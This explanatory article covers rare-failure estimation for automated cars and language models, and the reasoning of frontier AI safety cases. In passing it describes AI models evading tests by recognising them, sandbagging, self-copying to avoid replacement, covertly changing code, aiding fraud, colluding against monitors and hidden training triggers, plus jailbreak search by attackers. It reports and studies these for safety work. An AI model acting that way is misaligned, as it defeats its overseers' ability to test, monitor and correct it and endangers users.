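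The altered traffic must be able to produce every scenario in which the car could fail on a real road. Suppose the car also fails whenever a passing lorry hides the bus, which happens in one encounter in 20,000. This raises the true failure rate from 2 to 7 in 100,000. If the altered traffic contains no lorries, the estimate stays at 2 in 100,000 with an equally narrow error bar, and the engineers could not detect the mistake from the results.

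Including the lorry at a tiny probability satisfies the condition but hardly helps. If one altered encounter in a million has a lorry in the way, about 999 of every 1,000 batches will contain no lorry, assuming 1,000 runs per batch, and will give an estimate that is too low. The remaining batch will contain a failure with a weight of 50 and give an estimate of about 5%. The average over many batches is correct, but a company normally runs only one batch.

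The ideal *g* is ordinary traffic restricted to the scenarios where the car fails. Every run would then be a failure with the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But engineers would need to know that probability already to compute the weight. In practice, they often approach the ideal in rounds, running a batch, seeing which scenarios led to failures, and making similar ones more common in the next batch.

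### Speeding up tests of automated cars

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied this method to vehicles that cut in front of an automated car. (This is a different Zhao from the one who worked on conservative Bayesian inference.) They began with 403,581 lane changes recorded in Michigan and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each one by the speed of the vehicle cutting in, its distance, and the time left before a collision. They then fitted distributions to these values and shifted the distributions to make dangerous cut-ins more frequent. The car under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

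| Event | Miles needed in ordinary driving | Miles needed in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the car comes too close) | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

These distances are enough to estimate each rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence. Much of the speed-up comes from leaving out uneventful driving. For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the average 7.6 miles of driving between such cut-ins.

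Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending mid-air collisions. A learning algorithm controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses. Without the penalty, the search would be too easy. In a driving simulation, for example, the algorithm could always make an oncoming car swerve into the car under test at the last moment.

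Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The algorithm controlled one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The researchers had deliberately kept the driving software simple, and it ignored anyone not yet in the road. The algorithm found this weakness and had pedestrians step out in front of the car.

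A developer can add such findings to a catalogue, but they don't give a failure rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search generally cannot prove that failures are absent. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the search tends to find failures no driver could avoid and to rediscover the same types. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search.

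Estimating a failure rate over a whole drive is harder than over one cut-in. The weight of a drive is a product of ratios, one for each decision by each surrounding vehicle. If every vehicle behaves oddly all the time, the weights vary enormously and a few runs largely determine the estimate. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by having the surrounding vehicles drive normally almost all the time, which keeps the ratios at 1. At selected moments, one vehicle may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by a neural network. "Dense" refers to the network's training, which leaves out moments with no risk of a crash. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

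The next table shows how many test runs they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
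| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln running open-source driving software. It drove on empty tracks among virtual vehicles, which a computer kept synchronised with the car's movements.

For the first row, Feng and colleagues checked the method against about 234 million simulated runs in ordinary traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, but after weighting, the rates agreed overall and for each type of crash. Nobody can make the same check with a real car, because it would have to complete 25 million runs. The check matters because one way of training the network produced more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate.

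More recent work continues to combine learning with simulation. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (July 2026), for example, proposes using risk fields, which indicate how dangerous each part of a traffic scene is, to guide learning when crashes are too rare to give much signal.

### How simulator error limits the claim

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the altered traffic gives the same expected crash rate as the simulator's ordinary traffic. A safety case needs separate evidence that the simulator's ordinary traffic resembles traffic on a real road.

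Suppose an edge-on arm in low sun appears in one in 10,000 encounters in the school-bus company's simulator, but in one in 2,000 on the road. Suppose also that the simulated car fails in 20% of these encounters and the real one in 60%. The true failure rate is then 30 in 100,000, while the simulation gives 2 in 100,000, plus or minus 10%. A million more runs would narrow that margin but would not correct the estimate.

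Rare-event estimates are especially sensitive to assumptions about extremes, where data are scarce. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted their measure of how soon a collision would occur almost equally well, with a difference of 0.23% on their scale. They chose the exponential for simplicity, but a Pareto distribution has a heavier tail. With a shape parameter of 0.1, it produces values of at least ten times the average more than 12 times as often as an exponential with the same average. Crashes come from that tail, so a choice that makes little difference to ordinary cut-ins can change the estimated crash rate considerably.

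The way a simulation models other road users is another source of error. In the crossing simulation by Koren and colleagues, pedestrians on average keep walking regardless of what the car does, though real pedestrians may jump back or freeze. The "most likely" failure is therefore the most likely for these simplified pedestrians. The researchers list a more realistic pedestrian model as future work.

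A simulator also leaves things out. Feng and colleagues refer to a standard six-layer description of driving scenarios, but their study mainly covers two layers, the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles. Weather, temporary changes such as roadworks, and road signs and rules belong to the other layers. So neither the ordinary nor the altered traffic could include a stop arm in low sun, and comparing the two could not reveal the omission. The track tests replaced the simulated car with a real one, but the other vehicles were still virtual, so the tests could not show whether the car's sensors would detect real vehicles.

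Engineers can reduce these errors by repeating some simulated scenarios on a track, as Waymo does, and by checking how much the estimate changes when they vary a doubtful assumption. If the estimated crash rate is ten times higher with the heavier tail, they should use the higher figure in the safety case or explain why the lower one is right.

### Rare outputs of language models

Evaluators of a language model can run the model itself instead of a simulation, but they have to make assumptions about what users will ask. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a simplified version of the problem. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce one particular output on a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when that output is too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size.

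The researchers studied three very small models, and the rare output was a single token, meaning a word or part of a word. The inputs were random strings of several types, such as English words or pieces of computer code. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

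Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another, called activation extrapolation, used the numbers inside the model just before it chose a token. It split each set of numbers into two uncorrelated parts and recombined the parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turned 65,000 real samples into over four billion artificial ones. Both approaches were more accurate than random sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

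Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy, because the outputs behave like random numbers. A model with a well-hidden dangerous behaviour might present a similar problem.

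Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search never finds an input that produces them. Extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats two parts as independent when they are not really so. They propose a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common steps. At each step, it keeps the samples closest to the target and generates variations on them. It then multiplies the proportions that survived each step, so nine steps with a one-in-ten survival rate give an estimate of one in a billion.

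The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. There is usually reason to prefer the heavier penalty in a safety case. An estimate of zero is the worst result, because a reader could easily mistake a failed search for evidence of safety.

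All of this work concerns single tokens from small models. A harmful plan involves many tokens, and Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one specific token could block it.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. To measure how much this matters, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful queries, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. They used an automated judge to identify harmful answers.

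Under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An evaluation that takes one answer per query can therefore miss a risk present in most of its test questions.

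Collecting 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. To meet the coverage condition, they kept the copy close enough to the original that it could still produce any answer the original could. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

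The comparison supports the method only for probabilities that brute force can measure. With 10,000 answers, an event with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up once on average, and the researchers left out queries for which brute force found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of about five in a trillion, and nobody has checked those directly. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and the judge's mistakes affect its estimates. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

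Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. Rewording one query about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording therefore gives little information about how the model will respond to the same request worded differently.

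### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a small test

Importance sampling works by causing many failures, and for some harms that may be dangerous even in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative method, which measures how close the model comes to failing on each query in a small test set and uses the highest scores to predict the worst case in a much larger set. The work came mostly from the AI company Anthropic.

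Their measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Under fairly general conditions, extreme-value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with maximums) says that the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which

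log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. As queries become ten times rarer, the magnitude of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The method assumes that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

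| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test could learn that a million users would probably include one whose query produces a harmful answer about 7% of the time.

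Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computing time, in most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of harmful answers in general.

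The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures describe the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 3,000 on average. A safety case that used such a forecast would need a wide margin.

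Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The researchers also forecast how often a model given different instructions would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, and again outperformed the simpler method. However, they always drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. They acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the two differ, as would happen if attackers adapted to the model.

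### When the test set lacks a kind of input

Even if the source is the same, a small test can miss a rare kind of query altogether. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how this affects the forecast. They divide its error into parts:

forecast − true worst case ≈ *T* + *C* − *G*

*T* is noise from the particular queries in the test, and with the usual settings it makes the forecast slightly too high on average. *C* arises because the true tail may curve away from the straight line in either direction. *G* appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test set lacks. It is never negative, so it can only make the forecast too low.

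The effect can be large. In the invented example above, suppose that one query in 100,000 is of a special kind that produces a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of containing none of them, in which case the table would be the same and the forecast for the worst query would still be one in 15. But a million users would send about ten such queries and get about five harmful answers.

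Schwarzer and Niekum also found forecasts that were too low on real data. They took messages labelled toxic that people had sent to chatbots, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

To fix this, they change the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, make the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce the error. But a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In one trial without a safeguard, the forecast error fell sharply, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising a risk score.

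In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply reduced the risk. It also made leaks far less likely. In a simple navigation game with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training did. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2.

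This result is promising for safety cases, since a forecast is more useful if the developer has reason to expect the tail to follow it. But the training needs examples of the rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum's new test sets contained only the kinds of inputs they had trained on, and the largest model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters. If a kind of attack appeared in neither the training nor the test, *G* would stay as large as before.

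The same limit applies to Angell and colleagues' forecast from rewritten queries. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to a test set and predicted the worst case in the other 70% well. If they split the rewrites individually, as their description suggests, there is about a 96% chance that all 309 original questions had at least one version in the test set. In that case, the experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new questions.

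Making the test distribution more like real use may not solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that could occur. This would help show whether a catastrophic output is possible, but the output's probability under that distribution would not be its frequency in service.

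Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries people actually send. The data would then include new kinds of query, and the developer could update the forecast before the worst case occurred, if milder examples of the new kind arrived first.

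## How safety cases for frontier AI models reason beyond their evaluations

Forecasts of a model's rarest answers cover one kind of harm and the kinds of query in the test set. A developer that releases a model has to make the much wider claim that it will not cause a catastrophe, whatever people ask of it and whatever tools they connect to it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains the main arguments for such a claim with the analogy of a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who can't walk, is in jail, or is firmly committed to obeying the law. The matching arguments for an AI model are that it lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, and that its training has made it behave well. A fourth argument, meant for more advanced systems, relies on the judgement of an AI adviser that people have good reason to trust.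 Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on safeguards, and then on trained behaviour as models become more capable.

### What makes models harder to test than cars

General-purpose models have no agreed operational design domain. A developer can publish a list of intended uses, but people will find others. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

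Some users also work hard to make a model misbehave. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past a model's refusals. Evaluators who try 1,000 random wordings will almost certainly find none that work, but an attacker who uses software to try 300,000 has a 95% chance of finding one, and can then publish it for others to use. People can make a rare failure common by exploiting it, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future risk. A driving hazard such as low sun, by contrast, does not become more common because a car handles it badly.

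Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In their example, an evaluator tells a model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent doing open-ended work inside a company might instead receive a fire-safety policy, a stream of chat about lunch and an email that mentions the update in passing. It would have to notice the opportunity and then act on it through software tools. Evaluators who rely on the short test therefore assume that the model's behaviour stays the same once it has tools, and that it stays the same across situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence against the first assumption is preliminary. Their criticism excludes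 capability tests, so it mainly affects safety arguments based on trained behaviour.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Developers now treat this as a practical problem, and Anthropic discusses it in the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Such recognition can greatly weaken the statistical evidence from tests. If a model passes 3,000 tests, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of one failure in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour the rest of the time, and the limit rises to one in 100. Evaluators seldom know the percentage, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

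### The argument from inability

An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't need a list of situations. If a car's motor cannot take it past 20 km/h on the flat, nobody has to measure its top speed on every flat street. Similarly, if a model fails at a task when evaluators give it as much help as possible, it should also fail for a user who gives it less.

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into claims that a developer must defend one by one. The table applies these claims to one of their examples, a model that supports itself online and copies itself until it has substantial resources.

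| Step | What the developer argues | What this assumes about untested situations |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A red team has listed the ways in which users or the model could bring about the harm | No route missing from the list is easier than the listed ones |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails a safe stand-in task, such as opening an account on a website for paid odd jobs, could not manage the real thing | Every route to the harm needs the skill that the stand-in measures |
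| Elicitation | The model fails even after evaluators have trained it on the task | No user will find a better way to draw out the ability |
| Safety margin | The model also fails at much easier versions of the task | New tools, further training and learning in service will add less ability than the margin allows |
| Conclusion | The model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting | All of the above |

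Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some routes. The developer therefore has to argue that its red team is about as good at finding routes as the people and models it is worried about. To do that, it has to work out who those people are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Evaluators need it because a model may do far better with careful prompting, or may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning the best method. Evaluators train the model on examples of people doing the task. This can still miss an ability the model has. The model might be able to do the task in a way the examples don't show, the examples might be too few or too similar, or the training might fail for technical reasons. A sufficiently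 advanced model might even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues say the assumptions behind the method are poorly understood.

The safety margin has to allow for all of this and for better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory or organises its work in steps. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin that covers improvements after the assessment, incomplete elicitation and people getting around safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave margins out of their thresholds.

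A developer can measure a margin only while the model still fails at something. According to a commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model could automate research and development have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to show what the models can't do. Anthropic kept its rating for that risk at "low", though the commentary suggests it did so with less conviction. Clymer and colleagues predicted this kind of difficulty. They rated inability arguments as strong for weak models but unsuitable for very capable ones, because a model that could do half of all paid mental work would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

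### The argument from safeguards

Once a developer can no longer show that its model is incapable of causing serious harm, it has to argue that something would stop the model or its users from doing so. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties this change to capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, which Astra reached for cybersecurity in 2026, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

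In the version set out by Clymer and colleagues, the argument goes like this:

1. Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A thief could run the model with no safeguards at all.
2. Safeguards restrict what users and the model can do, for example by filtering requests or having a second model monitor the first.
3. A red team has listed the ways to get around the safeguards.
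4. Neither the users nor the model can carry out the listed strategies. The evidence comes from proxy tasks, elicitation and a margin, as in an inability argument.
5. The harm will therefore not happen while the safeguards are in place.

Untested situations disappear mainly at the second and third steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example. In June 2026, Anthropic presented Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with Mythos 5 available only to a restricted group (Anthropic, 2026). In Fable 5, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when the system detects a potentially high-risk use, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. This fallback has the same weakness as a robotaxi's call to a remote assistant. If the system doesn't recognise a new kind of dangerous request, the more capable model answers it.

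The third step again depends on the red team, but here the team has advantages. It knows how the safeguards work, can try many attacks without losing its account, and can use AI to help. The developer can also make attacks harder after deployment. Clymer and colleagues suggest locking users out for longer after each failed attempt, as phones do after wrong PINs. They doubt that a red team could keep up with a model that can devise plans no person could.

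The argument also assumes that the deployed safeguards are the ones the red team tested, and that they are switched on. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) that it had not noticed at the time, and it retroactively changed one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse. Red-teaming would not have revealed a filter that was missing only in deployment. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not all of it.

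When one model monitors another, the developer also needs a reason to trust the monitor. Clymer and colleagues say this reason has to come from an argument about the monitor's trained behaviour, so arguments that rely on monitoring partly depend on arguments about trained behaviour.

### The argument from trained behaviour

In this argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm and that there may be nothing to stop it. The developer names a safety property, such as never seriously breaking the developer's rules, and has red teams search for violations wherever people can judge the model's behaviour reliably. If they find none, the developer argues that the property will hold throughout deployment.

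The last step covers every situation that nobody tested. The step before it also has a gap, because people can't reliably judge the model's behaviour on tasks too difficult for them to check.

In its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic makes this kind of argument in three stages. It starts with what it expected of the model beforehand, then turns to tests of the model's alignment (whether its aims match what its developers intend), and finally argues that the model could not have undermined those tests. This last stage, an inability argument, addresses the possibility that the model recognized it was being tested, since good results would be weak evidence of alignment if the model could fool the evaluators.

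Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four kinds of failure by frontier models acting as agents in simulated high-stakes situations, including covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. These simulations can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because researchers design them to provoke bad behaviour. But they do show that the safety property does not always hold, so a developer has to make the weaker argument that violations are rare and won't add up to a catastrophe.

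### Failures too rare for evaluations

Clymer and colleagues call a rare but catastrophic failure a "black swan". Evaluations can miss such a failure that then happens after release, because the model handles far more inputs once it is in use. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing the failure. At 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day.

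Testing alone can't show that failures are rare enough. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment. If a deployment has a billion conversations and a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, the model can fail in no more than about one conversation in a trillion to meet that limit. By the 3/*n* rule, evaluators would need three trillion conversations without a failure to show this.

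Their solution is fault tolerance, which they compare to fitting a car with an independent brake on each wheel. In one of their designs, an agent does the work while other models watch it, and three models would have to misbehave together to cause a catastrophe. If each fails once in 10,000 conversations and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a trillion conversations. Evaluators could support each rate with about 30,000 tests without a failure. But if one conversation in a million contains something that defeats all three models, a billion conversations would include about 1,000 joint failures. BMW's three sensors and Butler and Finelli's three versions of a program had the same weakness.

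The developer must therefore argue that nothing is likely to make the models fail together. Clymer and colleagues propose listing the possible causes and ruling them out one at a time:

| Possible shared cause | How a developer might rule it out |
|---|---|
| The models learned the same mistakes | Train them on different data and measure whether their errors coincide |
| The agent finds a way past all the monitors | Make a separate safeguard argument |
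| A jailbreak (an input designed to defeat safety training) works on every model | Show that the rules for users prevent the repeated attempts needed to find one |
| Somebody planted a hidden trigger during training | Filter the training data and tighten internal security |
| The models are only pretending to be safe | Show that they are not reasoning in this way |

This is a catalogue argument, so its strength depends on how complete the list is. Clymer and colleagues call their list illustrative and probably incomplete, and they rate the argument's maximum strength as moderate. They deliberately left out one cause, an ordinary input that happens to affect all the models because their internals are similar. They expect developers to rule this out easily by training the models to behave differently from one another. That seems optimistic, because a shared weakness that appears once in a million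 conversations would be hard to find by comparing errors on a test set.

Clymer has described elsewhere how one rare failure might spread. If an argument turned one copy of a model against people, that copy could repeat the argument to the others. Their failures would then be linked even if the original trigger occurred only once.

Conditions in deployment can also differ systematically from those in the evaluations, a problem Clymer and colleagues call distribution shift. Different models would be sensitive to different changes. A model that tells its graders what they want to hear may behave well until it gets work they can't check. Another may resist casual jailbreak attempts but not determined ones, or its preferences may drift over a long run. Clymer and colleagues recommend widening deployment in stages, so that the developer sees independent failures becoming more common before several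 happen at once.

A staged release gives no such warning about a model that pretends to be safe until it has a good chance of success. Evaluators cannot check whether any possible input would trigger bad behaviour, but Clymer and colleagues suggest they might be able to check whether the model is now reasoning deceptively. If they could, one finding about the model's reasoning would cover a great many untested situations. Some ways of checking would need years of further research into what happens inside models.

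### A worked example from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

The top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting it is in. DeepMind also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. It tested this second premise with two sets of proxy tasks, one for each ability.

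This structure has some redundancy. If the stealth tests and the awareness tests each had a hypothetical 10% chance of being wrong about the model, and their errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But a model that deliberately underperformed could fool both sets of tests at once, and the reviewers point out that DeepMind offers no proof that this didn't happen.

Barrett and colleagues praised the clarity of the argument, the thoughtful evaluations and DeepMind's decision to publish them. They thought it sensible to claim inability, which is easier than proving that the model's aims are good. They found DeepMind unusually open about the case's reliance on tests and about some of its weak points.

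They judged the test results to be moderate evidence for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in actual use, which is the claim that matters once the model is deployed. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had assessed the model alone or with the tools and memory it might have in use.

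The reviewers' most important objection is to the first premise. DeepMind reasons that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got through ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it.

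The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but how much it weakens the safety case depends on what counts as severe harm. DeepMind's paper did not define the term, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was below that. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described severe harm as harm to humanity, and even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet that standard. Still, if a single accepted change can cause severe harm, a model could cause it without the stealth that DeepMind tested for, and the tests would not provide evidence about that risk.

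Other gaps concern the case's scope. It applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse and misalignment separately, which leaves out harm that a person and a misaligned model cause together. A model might also weaken safety systems in ways its successor later exploits, which is easy to miss in a case about one model.

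The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or meant it only as research. If it was research, some of the criticism is too harsh. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

### How developers word their claims about untested use

Developers usually limit their safety claims to certain risks, describe the remaining risk in words, or compare the model with one they have already assessed. They rarely claim that a model is safe in every situation.

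Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for a case covering "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the August report's three threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the August report, thezvi finds it odd that the core threat models leave out cyber risks, and notes that the trust entitled to request an external review had not done so.

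Anthropic set the clearest limit on a claim in its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview. It explained in a correction that certain passages dealt with failures similar to those it had already identified in the model, "not all future alignment risks", so the argument does not extend to unknown kinds of failure.

Anthropic expresses the remaining risk in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and the report on Opus 4.6 uses almost the same phrase. By the time of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk to "low rather than very low", citing "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic was right to revise the rating, but it did so because of events that the assessment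 had not anticipated, which suggests that "very low" had been too confident about situations outside the tests.

Without a number, it is hard for outsiders to say what would contradict such a rating, but they can still check whether the evidence supports it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to some unpublished material when it checked Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

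Comparing a new model with an earlier one reduces the testing needed, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, argues that the model shows no new worrying tendencies and is no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had rated Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic's August report raised the rating for misalignment. Google DeepMind extends its results to models that don't yet exist. According to Barrett and colleagues, its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a critical level of some capability, models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach that level. Barrett and colleagues object that situational awareness and parts of stealth also make a product more useful, so DeepMind will be working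 to increase abilities whose absence the safety case relies on.

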